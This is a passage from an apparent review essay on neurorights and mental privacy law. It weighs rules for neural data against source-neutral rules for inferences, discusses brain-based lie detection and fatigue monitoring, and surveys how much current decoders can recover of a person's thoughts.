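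New rights also face tactical objections. The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre told Spichak (2025) that calling for them concedes that existing rights don't apply, which gives companies "a kind of a free pass". She would rather test the existing rights in court first. According to the Government of Spain, European governments have mostly taken a similar course by adapting their data protection and AI rules. The physician Joseph Fins has warned that strict rules could harm patients who are conscious but cannot move or speak, because they can't consent to the brain technology that might help them.

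Supporters of new rights can reply to Ryberg that people can hide things from ordinary mind reading, but a scanner takes that ability away. That seems to me the right place to draw a distinction, though a hidden camera or a keystroke logger also takes away some of that ability.

Supporters of special rights for brain data can reply that the job applicant's case is a reason to protect writing too, not to leave brain data unprotected. Horiuchi's comparison also works only because it holds the accuracy and the type of inference constant. Text analysis has no equivalent to a decoder that could detect unexpressed thoughts. Critics can accept this and point out that the case for special rights then depends on decoders that do not yet exist.

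### What Chile's Supreme Court protected

The campaign won its best-known legal victory in August 2023, though both sides can cite the ruling in their favour. Guido Girardi, a physician and former senator who had helped initiate Chile's constitutional amendment, bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. The free licence he chose gave him no access to his own recordings, which the company kept in its cloud and could share with third parties for purposes he had not specifically approved. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports that the Supreme Court found violations of his psychic integrity and privacy, and ordered Emotiv to delete the data.

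The ruling is a success for a right specific to the brain. But the dispute was about who kept the recordings and what the company could do with them, and Girardi did not have to show that anyone had decoded a thought. José Muñoz, who contributed to a brief on Girardi's behalf, now argues for rules based on how the data is used, which he says would protect the people it comes from without halting basic research (*Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from*, The Transmitter, 2026). American states define neural data differently from one another, which makes it harder for laboratories to collect and share recordings.

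### Cognitive biometrics as a middle position

Ienca and Farahany have moved beyond rules for neural data alone. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) proposes a category called cognitive biometric data, which covers neural measurements and other physiological and behavioural data, such as heart rate and eye movements, from which someone could infer what a person thinks, feels or wants. The paper calls many existing laws "overspecified and underinclusive" because they list particular kinds of data and miss others that carry similar risks.

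A review of the privacy policies of 17 brands of brain-computer interfaces, fitness wearables, and virtual- and augmented-reality headsets found that all the brain-interface and fitness companies collected cognitive biometric data in at least some circumstances. Five of the six headset makers either did so explicitly or had policies vague enough to permit it. A law that protected only brain recordings would not cover most of these products.

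The proposal still treats some data as sensitive before anyone misuses it, but not only data from the brain. Its weakness is that a category based on what data "could" reveal may include nearly everything a phone records. Even a record of when the phone's owner gets up might support a guess about her mood. Yet the category may still miss Horiuchi's job applicant. Magee and colleagues mention social media among the sources of risk, but it is hard to see how an old post counts as a biometric.

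### A source-neutral rule with tiers

Horiuchi tries to avoid both problems by applying the law to the inference. His source-neutral rule has three conditions. Technology must have produced or shaped a score, label, alert or other output, or someone must have set it up to do so. Someone must treat that output as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, attends, remembers, intends or decides. The output must also relate to an identifiable person. The rule applies whatever the vendor calls the output, so a company cannot avoid it by calling an attention score "engagement". A heart-rate reading is outside the rule until someone uses it to infer anxiety.

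The rule applies whether or not the inference is correct, and Horiuchi stresses that being covered by the rule does not make an inference valid or admissible. Duties begin when a company designs a system to draw such inferences. Further duties apply when the system produces an output about someone, and again when an institution acts on that output.

Seven questions then settle how strict the duties are:

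1. Does the rule apply at all? If not, the practice falls outside the scheme.
2. Does a system infer a person's state and use it, without her consent and without a human decision in between, to change her treatment, bodily action, communication or an important choice? If so, the law presumes the practice forbidden.
3. Does anyone conceal the inference or its use from her? This matters for a second route to prohibition, described below.
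4. Does the result feed into a major decision, for example about work, education, insurance or policing? If so, the practice belongs in Tier 3.
5. Would refusing cost her something important, with no equivalent alternative? This also leads to Tier 3.
6. Is the sensor invasive or closely integrated with her body, is the monitoring continuous, does a third party learn something especially sensitive, or is she vulnerable through age, illness or dependence? Any of these requires at least Tier 2.
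7. Could a mistaken intervention do serious harm that would be hard to reverse? If so, Tier 3 is the minimum.

Everything else falls into Tier 1. A typical case is an app that helps its user reflect on her mood and keeps the results on her phone. The provider must explain what it claims the app measures and how uncertain the results are, let her delete them, and send them to no one by default. Tier 2 also requires validity tests, including tests on different groups and on people who do not cooperate, along with renewable permission and a way to pause. In Tier 3, someone independent must review the system, the institution must validate it for the actual use, and a human reviewer must have authority to disregard the score.

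The second route to prohibition requires that a practice be covert or hard to refuse, that it concern what Horiuchi calls a core attribute, such as mental health, political commitment or intention, and that it serve either a major decision or manipulation. If the storage company in the arson example had hidden the purpose of its scans, its conduct would probably qualify. It would qualify equally if the company had inferred the same tendency from applicants' emails.

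Horiuchi distinguishes the harm caused by wrong inferences from the harm caused by correct ones. Someone can lose a job because of a wrong score, while an accurate score can expose a person's secret or reveal weaknesses to a manipulator. Better accuracy reduces the first kind of harm but may increase the second, so a company can't meet its privacy duties by improving its decoder.

The scheme also keeps some special treatment for the brain. Implanted sensors carry extra duties for surgical safety and removal, and devices that stimulate the brain need an emergency stop. These requirements answer much of the objection that source-neutral rules ignore the body. Muñoz's approach suggests a different objection, that a law could regulate harmful uses and leave the data alone. Horiuchi agrees wherever the law can define the harmful act directly. But a score may pass through several companies before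 anyone acts on it, and by then nobody may know that it came from a clinic and was never meant for hiring.

He concedes that nobody has tested his thresholds. His rule also excludes raw recordings that nobody has used to infer a mental state, even if someone could decode them later, and this gap favours the neurorights side. A company that stored Girardi's EEG without scoring his attention or mood would have no duties to him under the rule, though general data law might still protect him. A right over neural data covers the recording from the start. It is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can recognise an EEG sensor more quickly than she can find out how a company uses a score.

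### Whether thoughts are in the head

Both sides have mostly assumed that a thought is somewhere in the brain, where a good enough instrument could find it. Rainey challenges that assumption in *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content* (2025). Externalism is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker's head.

Rainey adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. On a planet otherwise just like Earth, the metal people call gold has a different chemical structure. A woman on Earth and her exact double on the other planet both think "my ring is gold". Their brains may match, but they are thinking about different metals, and a scan would not show the difference.

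Tyler Burge's version depends on language. Donald has gout and believes he does not have arthritis, which is mistaken because gout is a form of arthritis. In a community where the word "arthritis" excluded gout, a man in exactly the same physical state would be right. Andy Clark and David Chalmers add that someone who relies on a notebook as others rely on memory has part of his memory on paper. Enactivists, who regard perception as a skilled activity, hold that even seeing a pink square involves the eyes, body and surroundings as well as the brain.

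Rainey wants to raise enough doubt to replace talk of mind reading with "mental state prediction", but he does not claim to prove externalism. Reading implies that the content is already there, like words on a page, whereas a decoder only makes a prediction.

If he is right, no scan by itself can reveal the content of a thought, but this protects people less than it may seem to. An interrogator knows the suspect's surroundings, speaks his language and can look for his notebook. Combined with that knowledge, a brain measurement might still reveal what the suspect would rather hide. States such as pain and drowsiness also seem to depend less on the outside world than beliefs about gold do. The argument is a bigger problem for rules that cover only brain data, because the facts that give a signal its meaning may come from elsewhere.

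### Claims that outrun the devices

The rights literature often moves quickly from discussing brain recordings to discussing the contents of the mind. Rainey notes that a 2023 interview with Yuste and his colleague Jared Genser in *The Atlantic* appeared under a headline about the right not to have one's mind read. The British jurors likewise believed that brain data inherently captures subconscious thoughts and intentions. But most devices on sale have a few EEG sensors, according to Mediafax's *Dispozitivele care monitorizează creierul sunt folosite pentru antrenarea AI, fără știrea utilizatorilor*, a Romanian account of an investigation by the journal *Science*. These sensors can pick up patterns associated with sleep or attention, but cannot directly reveal what someone is thinking.

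In an article republished by SoylentNews (2026), the neuroethicist Anna Wexler says she sees no reason for alarm about the brain in particular, because anything neural data can really show today "can be revealed through other means". Farahany, in the same article, still wants separate rules because she considers data about what people think and feel the most intimate there is. They disagree partly because Wexler is describing current devices, while Farahany is thinking about what neural data could reveal.

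Farahany's side has a good reason not to wait, because brain recordings that reveal little now may reveal more to a later decoder, and the people recorded cannot take them back. Interaxon, which makes the Muse headband, confirmed to *Science* that it had trained an AI model on about 50,000 hours of its users' brain recordings. Stored video carries the same risk, though, so the argument supports limiting storage in general as much as protecting brain data.

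Exaggeration occurs on both sides. Magee and colleagues write that EEG, eye-tracking and heart-rate data can predict traits such as sexual orientation and personality with "remarkable accuracy". Horiuchi is more careful about the alternatives to brain data. He cites a study in which language models' estimates of people's personality traits from their Facebook posts had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the users' own reports. A correlation of that size accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation between people.

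### When the inference is wrong

In the Hastings Center Report, Jennifer Chandler gives two ways in which brain data may threaten mental privacy. The data may support an inference about the mind, or someone may make a decision about a person because they believe it does. An employer who relies on a worthless test may reject an applicant as depressed, which harms her even though the employer has learned nothing about her.

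Such mistakes can arise in several ways. Researchers usually find a pattern by averaging over a group, and it may not hold for a particular person. Chandler calls this the group-to-individual problem. A laboratory experiment may also fail to reproduce the mental state that matters outside the lab, since a volunteer who lies about a playing card has little in common with a defendant who lies to avoid prison.

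People often infer a mental state in order to infer something else, such as a past event or future conduct. *Knowing the Mind from Brain Data*, the sequel to *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, warns that errors may compound when one model's output feeds another. If a decoder identifies hostility correctly 80 per cent of the time, and predictions of violence from hostility are also right 80 per cent of the time, both steps will be right in only 64 per cent of cases, assuming independent errors. The article adds that the harm may fall on minorities whom the models underrepresent, and that predictions may be self-fulfilling. For example, a pupil whom a school expects to be inattentive may get less teaching and so learn less.

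Whether a false inference violates privacy is debatable. If mental privacy is control over whether others learn one's mental states, a company that draws a false conclusion about someone has not breached her privacy. Any wrong lies in how the company treats her. A careful doctor can misdiagnose a patient without wronging her, but an institution wrongs someone when it imposes a serious loss on her based on evidence too weak to justify it, or when it trusts a brain measurement over her own account without good reason. The inference should be more reliable when she has more to lose.

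Alegre's *The United Nations Has Sounded the Alarm on Mind-Reading Tech* describes the case of Aditi Sharma, whom an Indian court convicted of murder in 2008 after a brain test that supposedly showed direct knowledge of the crime. She later got bail pending her appeal, amid doubts about the forensic evidence. A bad inference from her emails could have done similar harm, which supports having the same rules for inferences from any source. Still, a defendant would find it much harder to explain an electrical pattern she never knew she had produced than to explain what she meant by an email.

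### One distracted clerk and three sensors

Suppose an insurance clerk stops typing and looks out the window for ten minutes. Her employer's software labels her "distracted", and the company dismisses her partly because of the label. The software might have used an EEG headband, a webcam that tracks her eyes, or a log of her typing speed. Assume all three are equally accurate.

A right that covers only neural data protects the clerk from the headband, but her employer can switch to the webcam and get the same label. A neurorights advocate would still call the headband worse. The clerk can pretend to concentrate by keeping her eyes on the screen and her fingers moving, which may work with the other two sensors, but the headband might still register that her mind is wandering.

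Cognitive biometrics would cover the headband and the webcam. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, similarly classes eye tracking as indirect neural data, according to EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026). The typing log is a borderline case because it records behaviour that might reveal a mental state, but a keyboard is not a body sensor in the ordinary sense.

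Under Horiuchi's rule, the scheme does not cover a log that reports only her typing speed until the software labels her distracted. All three systems then belong in Tier 3, because the label affects her job. The employer must tell her what part the label plays, show that the label is valid for this kind of work, and let a human reviewer overrule it. If the label went only to her, as a private reminder, the continuous monitoring would still put the system in Tier 2.

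The scheme is surprisingly lenient if the employer keeps the monitoring secret. That would breach the duty to tell her, but it would probably not trigger the presumption of prohibition, because a passing lapse of attention is not a core attribute. The presumption would apply if the software labelled her as having an attention disorder, because that label concerns her mental health.

Muñoz, Susser and Cabrera would first ask why the employer wants the label. Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) describes headbands that monitor the alertness of truck drivers and miners. An alert that stops a drowsy driver protects her and others on the road. The clerk's lapse endangers nobody, and recording it in her personnel file serves a different purpose, whichever sensor detected it.

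The label may also be false. She may have been looking out of the window while working out why two claims for the same accident gave different dates. Whether that counts as distraction depends on what her job required that afternoon, which none of the three sensors records.

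## The view that some brain-based screening can be justified

Some lawyers and philosophers accept particular uses of brain measurements by courts or employers, but they don't defend screening in general. Frederick Schauer, a legal theorist at the University of Virginia, argued that brain-scan lie detection might be good enough for some purposes in court even if scientists consider it unproven. Farahany wants mental privacy to be the rule but would let an airline check whether a pilot is falling asleep. A group of European scholars thinks human rights law may already permit some brain tests without the person's consent.

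### A test that helps the defence

Schauer made his case in a 2010 article, "Can Bad Science Be Good Evidence?". Jed Rakoff, a federal judge who worked with Schauer on a MacArthur Foundation project about law and neuroscience, sets out the argument in *Fred Schauer* (2026). American courts admit scientific evidence only if it meets standards that scientists would recognise. Under the older *Frye* rule, the method must be generally accepted in its field, and under the *Daubert* rule judges consider factors such as testing and peer review. Courts are much less strict about other evidence. Jurors may disbelieve a witness because of his demeanour, although many studies have found such judgements inconsistent and unreliable. If a judge excludes an imperfect lie detector, the jury falls back on what Schauer called "the nonscience that lurks in the heads of judges and jurors".

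Schauer also thought that the necessary accuracy depends on what a party wants to prove. In a lecture reported in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Schauer*, he conservatively put the accuracy of fMRI lie detection at 60 per cent and said that untrained people rarely do better. He would want a higher figure before convicting anyone on a scan alone, but he considered 60 per cent enough to raise a reasonable doubt. An innocent defendant could therefore have a good claim to use a test too weak for the prosecution. On this view, scientists can measure a test's error rate, but judges or legislators set the legal cutoff, a division of labour described in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Using Imaging to Identify Deceit*.

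How much doubt such a test can raise depends on the rest of the case. Suppose it labels 60 per cent of liars as lying and 60 per cent of honest people as honest. A "truthful" result is then 1.5 times as likely from an innocent defendant as from a guilty one (0.6 ÷ 0.4). If the other evidence puts the probability of guilt at 95 per cent (odds of 19 to 1), the result lowers it to about 93 per cent. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Schauer on (fMRI) Lie Detection in the Law (Part Two)* (2012), reconstructing a related paper, uses 70 per cent reliability, which would lower the probability to about 89 per cent. So the scan would help acquit an innocent person only if the prosecution's case was already close to failing. Schauer could answer that most evidence is like this. Mind Hacks' *fMRI lie detection and the Wonder Woman problem* (2010) quotes his remark that slight evidence "is a large part of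 the law".

A more practical objection is that the defence can arrange the test in private. In *United States v. Semrau*, a health-care fraud case, the court excluded an fMRI lie test. According to *Brain Imaging and Courtroom Deception* (2017), the prosecutors had not known about the test beforehand and could not evaluate the questions. If errors were independent, a guilty defendant who took the 60 per cent test three times would pass at least once 78 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for an innocent one. A single pass, shown to the jury without the failures, would therefore be almost worthless as evidence. Courts could deal with this by making the defence announce the test in advance and disclose every result.

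A relaxed standard is harder to limit to defendants. Schauer did not want to admit junk science, and he expected opposing experts and cross-examination to expose weak results. But Rakoff doubts that Schauer's approach would keep junk science from juries as well as *Daubert* has. Rakoff's own example in favour of the approach would have helped the prosecution. After the anthrax letters of 2001, scientists working secretly for the FBI developed a new way of tracking changes in the spores and linked the letters to a sample kept by a government researcher, Bruce Ivins, who killed himself before any trial. Rakoff thinks that existing rules would probably have excluded this evidence and that Schauer's approach would rightly have admitted it. A court that wants to help innocent defendants without helping prosecutors would need to say so.

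### Fatigue in drivers and pilots

Farahany's exception for fatigue depends on danger to other people. In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, she says that employees should have mental privacy by default and that an employer needs a genuine, lawful reason to override it. In her view, a commercial driver's or pilot's privacy does not outweigh society's interest in being protected from their fatigue. The employer may have only the data that this reason justifies. Brain waves carry a lot of information, but an algorithm can extract the fatigue level alone, and the employer has no right to data about the driver's feelings, general thoughts or romantic interest in a colleague.

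The action principle gives little reason to object to this. Drowsiness is neither an opinion nor an intention, and a dispatcher who tells a sleepy driver to take a break doesn't blame him for anything. Breath tests for alcohol have a similar purpose. Farahany says in Welcome to the Jungle's *How neurotech could boost your performance at work* (2024) that most people judge their own fatigue poorly, so asking the driver how he feels may not be enough.

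Workers who agree to monitoring may have little choice. When the supermarket chain Tesco made warehouse staff wear armbands that tracked their work, most of those who objected could not easily find a better job, Farahany writes in Duke Magazine's *The extent of employee surveillance is greater than you know*. OnLabor's *Neuro-surveillance and the right to be humans at work* calls for urgent restrictions on mental surveillance because managers already have "quasi-dictatorial" powers over workers. The industry also recognises the problem. Daniel Bongers worked for SmartCap, which makes an EEG headband for drivers, and Bongers and Fisher (2016) warn mines that praise for a fatigue monitor may reflect pressure to please management, especially among contract operators.

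This objection weakens the employer's argument more than Farahany's. If the danger to others justifies the sensor, it does so whether or not the driver signs a form. By the same reasoning, his signature can't justify collecting data unrelated to the danger.

The more serious worry is that employers will start to measure more than fatigue. An EEG headband records a waveform, and software calculates a fatigue score from it, so an employer may be able to get a different score from the same headband by changing the software. In the World Economic Forum's *They're already here* (2016), Farahany predicted that monitors like SmartCap's could later track attention, productivity and early signs of dementia. Emotiv has since marketed earbuds to employers for measuring stress and attention. It has also worked with the software company SAP on a system that shares such readings with managers as well as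 workers. An employer can defend each new measurement as a small addition to one that the workforce already accepts.

### Replacing worse methods

Institutions already screen people's minds by other means. More than 40 per cent of companies use cognitive ability tests in hiring, according to surveys cited by the Los Angeles Times (2023). The polygraph has been the main lie detector in American criminal justice for a century. Leonetti (2017) explains that it measures sweating, blood pressure, heart rate and breathing as signs of anxiety, which is itself an imperfect sign of lying. Judges and juries also infer mental states, and their conclusions can make the difference between probation and decades in prison, as Shen and Jones (2011) note in *Brain Scans as Evidence*.

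Schauer's comparison extends to all these practices. An honest but nervous applicant may fail a polygraph, and a shy one may do badly in an interview. If the institution is going to judge them anyway, it seems fairer to use the method that makes fewer mistakes. Even brain measurements that are no better than existing methods might be worth using alongside them. In one study of forensic psychiatric patients, adding brain imaging to standard risk assessment raised the accuracy of reoffending predictions from 64 to 82 per cent. With better predictions, a board could release some people it would otherwise have confined.

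The argument assumes, however, that the institution has to judge someone's mind. A jury must decide whether to believe a witness, but an employer can often hire a clerk without finding out how her mind works. Cognitive tests may already screen out autistic applicants who could do the job, and a more accurate test might only exclude them more consistently. A company might also add a scan without dropping the interview, so a nervous applicant could be rejected on either. The comparison therefore supports brain measurement only where a decision about someone's mind is unavoidable and the scan corrects the errors of a worse method.

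### Threats serious enough to outweigh mental privacy

People have strong interests in bodily privacy, but the police may take blood or DNA from a suspect against his will. *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law* (Ligthart, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) examines whether brain measurements should be treated so differently. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the state may interfere with private life if the interference has a clear basis in law, serves a legitimate interest such as national security or the prevention of crime, and is necessary for that interest and proportionate to it. A more serious intrusion therefore needs a more important aim.

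The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly accepted compulsory DNA sampling for identification under this test, although a cell sample contains sensitive information about a person's health and ethnic origin. Ligthart and colleagues doubt that a brain response showing that someone recognises a particular gun is more personal than such information. They also point out that the law can already require a witness to search her memory and truthfully report what she remembers.

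Proportionality depends partly on the type of measurement. An EEG recognition test can measure one brainwave, the P300, in response to one knife. An fMRI scan for the same purpose records activity across the whole brain, and further analysis might reveal a medical condition or sexual tendencies. The court has held that keeping a cell sample interferes with private life even if the police use only a small part of its information, and the same reasoning would count against the scan.

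Ligthart and colleagues conclude that some non-consensual brain reading could be lawful, but they do not conclude that states should adopt it. They concede that DNA sampling identifies people without disclosing their mental states. A stored scan can also yield new information when someone analyses it again years later, which a witness statement normally can't.

Ligthart has since set stricter limits. In *Guiding Principles for States on Human Rights*, Ligthart and Istace (2025) in principle require consent throughout criminal justice, and hold that the right against self-incrimination rules out forcing suspects to take recognition or lie tests. The 2020 paper had already said that this right generally covers tests that need the suspect's cooperation. The argument from serious threats can therefore justify less than the comparison with DNA suggests.

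A grave threat doesn't make a poor test useful. If security staff scan thousands of travellers to find one bomber, the lives at stake justify stopping the people the test flags only if the test can distinguish the bomber from other travellers well enough to reduce the danger. Officials who want to use the test may overestimate both the threat and the test's accuracy.

### When refusal looks like guilt

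A voluntary test can put pressure on people who do not want to take it. Suppose one of a warehouse's 100 employees has stolen from it, and the manager offers everyone a brain test. Ninety of the innocent employees take it to clear their names. The other nine refuse for reasons such as disliking scanners or hiding an illness. The thief refuses too. Refusing therefore raises the probability that an employee is the thief from one in 100 to one in ten. This gives the manager some reason to suspect all ten who refused, although nine of them are innocent. The more people trust the test, the fewer innocent employees will dare to refuse, and the more suspicious the remaining ones will look.

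Bongers and Fisher describe a mild form of this in mining. They say that an operator who criticizes a fatigue monitor may have a genuine concern, but may also be objecting for fear that it will reveal a health problem. A manager who assumes the motive is fear can dismiss a sound complaint and start to wonder about the operator's health.

Schauer's argument raises the same difficulty in court. If innocent defendants commonly presented brain tests, jurors might ask why this defendant had not. A judge could tell them not to hold the missing test against the defendant, but they would still notice it. A prosecutor could also offer to drop a charge if the suspect passed, which would put pressure on the suspect to take the test without formally requiring it.

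An institution can prevent suspicion of people who refuse brain-based screening by requiring everyone to take it, but this takes away the choice to refuse. It could instead offer an equivalent test that doesn't measure the brain, and keep supervisors from finding out which test each person chose. That would work for fatigue, which can be tested in other ways.

### A fatigue sensor in a haul truck

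The writers who allow some brain measurement do not all attach the same conditions, but five recur or follow from what they say:

1. Necessity: no less intrusive method would achieve the purpose.
2. Proportionality: the benefit is large enough to justify the intrusion.
3. A narrow question: the measurement reveals only what the purpose requires.
4. Proven validity: the test works for the people and setting in which the institution uses it.
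5. Limits on reuse: nobody keeps the data for other purposes or passes it to people who don't need it.

A mine might require its haul-truck drivers to wear an EEG headband. TimminsToday's *Wearables aiding mine truck drivers in battling on-the-job fatigue* describes a SmartCap band that gives drivers live readings and warns them before a microsleep, a brief involuntary lapse into sleep. A dispatcher is available to help.

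Whether the headband is necessary depends on the alternatives. The National Mining Association describes trials of two-minute alertness tests that workers took on a tablet before and after their shifts. Those tests can keep an exhausted driver out of the cab, but they can't detect drowsiness that starts halfway through the night. Talebi, Rogers and Drews studied a smartwatch app that measures reaction times to colours on its screen during the shift. The app doesn't measure brain activity, but it needs the driver's attention while he is working. The mine should also consider shorter shifts, which would reduce fatigue rather than just detect it. If drivers still fall asleep on reasonable shifts and the watch fails to detect it, the headband is probably necessary.

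The headband is easier to justify as proportionate. A loaded haul truck can kill people in its path, while an alarm only requires the driver to take a short break. This balance changes if the mine docks his pay for the break, because he then has a reason to keep driving and defeat the sensor.

The screening is also narrow. SmartCap's *Fatigue Levels An Inside Look* describes a scale from 1 (hyper-alert) to 5 (involuntary sleep), of which the product reports only levels 2 to 4. A driver's ability to resist sleep directly affects whether he can control the truck, and the reported level does not show why he is tired.

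The evidence of validity is weaker. EdanSafe's *SmartCap Validation* (2015), a vendor letter, reports that researchers at the University of Chile found that the headband's signals matched clinical EEG and that field data followed the expected daily rhythm. These findings support the claim that the sensor detects something related to sleepiness, but they do not establish how many dangerous lapses the headband misses or whether it prevents accidents. Bongers himself called external validation the main problem with such products. In *A method for external validation of fatigue monitoring technologies*, he wrote that manufacturers' internal studies were rarely independent and that there was no standard model for field validation. A mine would therefore need to test the device on its own drivers before relying on it.

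The last condition depends on what happens to the recordings. In Equipment World's *SmartCap integrates camera-free worker fatigue monitoring into hard hats*, a company representative says that the data is labeled with an ID number instead of a name, and that the system needs no camera in the cab. An ID number gives workers little protection from a manager who can match it to the roster. It would be safer to calculate the fatigue level in the cab, warn the driver and delete the waveform.

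The principles' defenders would disagree about what the dispatcher may see. Farahany would let the employer see the fatigue level. Ligthart and Istace accept neurotechnology at work if it is necessary and proportionate to an aim such as safety, but say employers should not monitor workers' brain activity in real time, because surveillance may lead people to censor their own thinking. Their rule seems to permit an alarm in the cab but not a live feed to the office. The clear advantage of a live feed is that a dispatcher can stop a driver who ignores the alarm. A reasonable compromise would alert the dispatcher only when the driver doesn't respond, without sending her a running record of his brain activity.

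### The same headband used to infer mood or loyalty

If the mine updated the software to report whether drivers are content, it might call this a safety measure, since an angry person may drive badly. But mood is a much less direct sign of danger than falling asleep, and the mine can detect dangerous driving from the truck's speed and braking, so the new score isn't necessary. It also isn't limited to a narrow question, because a driver may be unhappy about his marriage or his manager, neither of which is the mine's concern. Evidence that the headband detects sleepiness doesn't show that it can detect anger.

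The potential for reuse is also worse. Farahany gave 80,000 Hours the example of an employee who asks for a 10 per cent raise after being offered 2 per cent. Her employer checks her brain data and finds that she was delighted with the 2 per cent and frightened when she asked for more. He could afford the 10 per cent, but now knows that he does not have to pay it. Horiuchi attributes this kind of harm to accurate inferences, so better validation would not prevent it.

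Screening workers for loyalty fails an earlier test, which is whether the aim is legitimate. Farahany also imagines an employer who notices that several workers' brainwaves are synchronising, combines this with other surveillance, and works out that they are organising a union. Preventing workers from organising isn't a legitimate aim, so the question of whether it requires a brain measurement doesn't arise.

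A mine that stores explosives might have a better reason to worry about loyalty, because a disloyal employee could steal them. Its aim would be legitimate and the possible harm serious. But it could control access to the store and count the stock instead, and it would struggle to limit what a loyalty test revealed. Unlike drowsiness, which is a present condition that passes after rest, loyalty involves a person's attitudes to her employer or country and may include her politics. If the test revealed political convictions, it would probably interfere with the part of freedom of thought that European law treats as absolute, and no threat could then justify it.

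## What decoders can recover of a person's thoughts

Much of the case for special rights over brain data depends on the possibility that a decoder could pick up a thought the person never expressed. Decoders have improved greatly since the striped-patch experiments, and some now turn brain activity into sentences or realistic images. But the volunteers in those studies lay still, paid attention and thought about what the researchers asked them to. A traveller at a border or a suspect in custody might refuse to do any of that.

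### Five criteria for judging a decoder

Mecacci and Haselager (2017), in *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading*, propose five criteria for judging whether a method could threaten mental privacy in practice:

1. Accuracy: how often the method identifies the right mental state.
2. Reliability: how well its results hold up over time and from one person to another.
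3. Informativity: how much the result says about the question someone wants to answer.
4. Concealability: how far someone could use the method without the person knowing.
5. Enforceability: how far someone could use it against the person's will.

A decoder can be accurate and still reveal little about what someone is thinking. Mecacci and Haselager discuss work by Alexander Huth and colleagues, who mapped how the brain represents 12 broad domains of meaning, such as "person" and "time". Their map might help show that someone is thinking about a person, but a detective would want to know which person.

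Enforceability is the hardest criterion to meet, because a recording of brain activity depends on what the person does during it. She can move her muscles, which may add enough noise to make the data useless, though an examiner will probably notice. It is harder to detect if she lets her mind wander or does a different mental task. Even a shift of attention changes how the brain represents what someone is looking at. Volunteers could also sabotage a decoder during its development. If one of them says she is imagining a house while she imagines a boat, the decoder is trained on a wrong label, and the researchers usually have only her report to rely on.

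Mecacci and Haselager warn that consumer EEG headsets, sold for gaming, could already collect personal information without the wearer's knowledge. Collecting it secretly limits what can be learned, however, because the less actively someone works at a mental task, the harder it generally is to get meaningful data from her.

### What people hear, read and watch

The difficulty of decoding a thought depends heavily on where it comes from. When a volunteer watches a film, researchers know exactly what she is watching because they chose it. If they ask her to imagine a scene, they know the instruction but can't check what she pictured. If a thought is spontaneous, they depend entirely on her report to know what it was.

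Most language decoding concerns the first kind of content. In *Semantic Reconstruction of Continuous Language from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Tang and colleagues (2023) used fMRI to decode running language instead of single words from a list. Ienca (2026) explains in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* that methods of this type combine the brain data with a language model's predictions of the next words, and that they aim to recover the gist. He compares the result to a translation but doesn't consider it harmless, since reading someone's diary also takes interpretation.

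Portable sensors recover less. d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, pooled EEG recordings with recordings from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Their 723 participants read or listened to five million words in three languages. The decoder could identify some words that were absent from its training data, and it improved steadily with more data. It performed better with MEG than with EEG, and with reading than with listening. The decoded words came from material given to the participants, which an observer could have checked without measuring their brains.

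*Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) assumes that EEG carries too little information to recover whole sentences. It matches the signal to keywords and has a language model write a sentence around them. Control comparisons suggest that the EEG contributes information specific to each sentence, but the language model supplies much of the wording.

The most detailed results for silent video come from Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*. Six people each spent about 17 hours on the experiments over roughly six months. They watched 2,180 short clips, each of which had 20 captions written by other people. A language model turned every caption into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Horikawa trained a linear decoder to predict those numbers from fMRI activity. For a new clip, the decoder produced only a list of numbers. To turn it into text, a second language model proposed words, starting from a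 meaningless placeholder, and the program kept the versions whose meaning came closest to the decoded numbers. This process produced a short description after 100 rounds.

Horikawa scored each description by checking whether it matched the caption of the right clip better than the captions of other clips. With 100 candidates, where chance was 1 per cent, the right clip ranked first about half the time. The descriptions often conveyed that several things were interacting, even when they named the wrong things.

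### What people imagine on request

Horikawa then used written descriptions to cue the same six people to replay 72 of the clips from memory with their eyes closed. The decoder had learned only from brain activity recorded while people watched clips, but the descriptions it generated during recall could still be used to pick out the recalled clip from 100 candidates. This worked nearly 40 per cent of the time for the best participants and less often for the others.

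As a control, Horikawa also decoded the period in which participants read the written cue and prepared to imagine the clip. Accuracy fell for all six participants and was close to chance for most. Decoding apparently required them to make the effort to picture the scene, beyond being told which one to think about. A person who doesn't want to be decoded can decline to make that effort.

Images are harder to recover than descriptions. Imagining a scene reactivates much of the same high-level representation of meaning as seeing it, but only a faint, coarse version of the activity that carries visual detail. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) reviews attempts to reconstruct imagined images and compares published scores for seen and imagined ones. Human raters chose between two reconstructions, one from the correct brain recording and one from another, so guessing would score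 50 per cent. The decoder MIRAGE scored 84.2 per cent for seen images and 78.3 per cent for imagined ones. MindEye2's score fell from 83.1 to 57.0 per cent, and it was at chance for imagined simple shapes.

The scores come from fMRI and from averages over repeated trials, and they rest on two datasets from 11 participants. In every case scored against an image, the participant was recalling a picture she had memorised before the session. None of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed tested a reconstruction of a newly invented scene against an image of that scene. Reliability across people is also a problem, because the ability to form mental images varies widely. In people who cannot form them voluntarily, researchers could still decode some information from the visual cortex, but the patterns did not match those for seeing the same things.

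### Inner speech recorded by implants

Electrodes inside the brain give a much clearer signal. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) worked with four people who had lost intelligible speech to a stroke or to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons had placed arrays of tiny electrodes in the part of the cortex that controls speech movements. The researchers wanted to let participants communicate without the tiring effort of trying to speak aloud.

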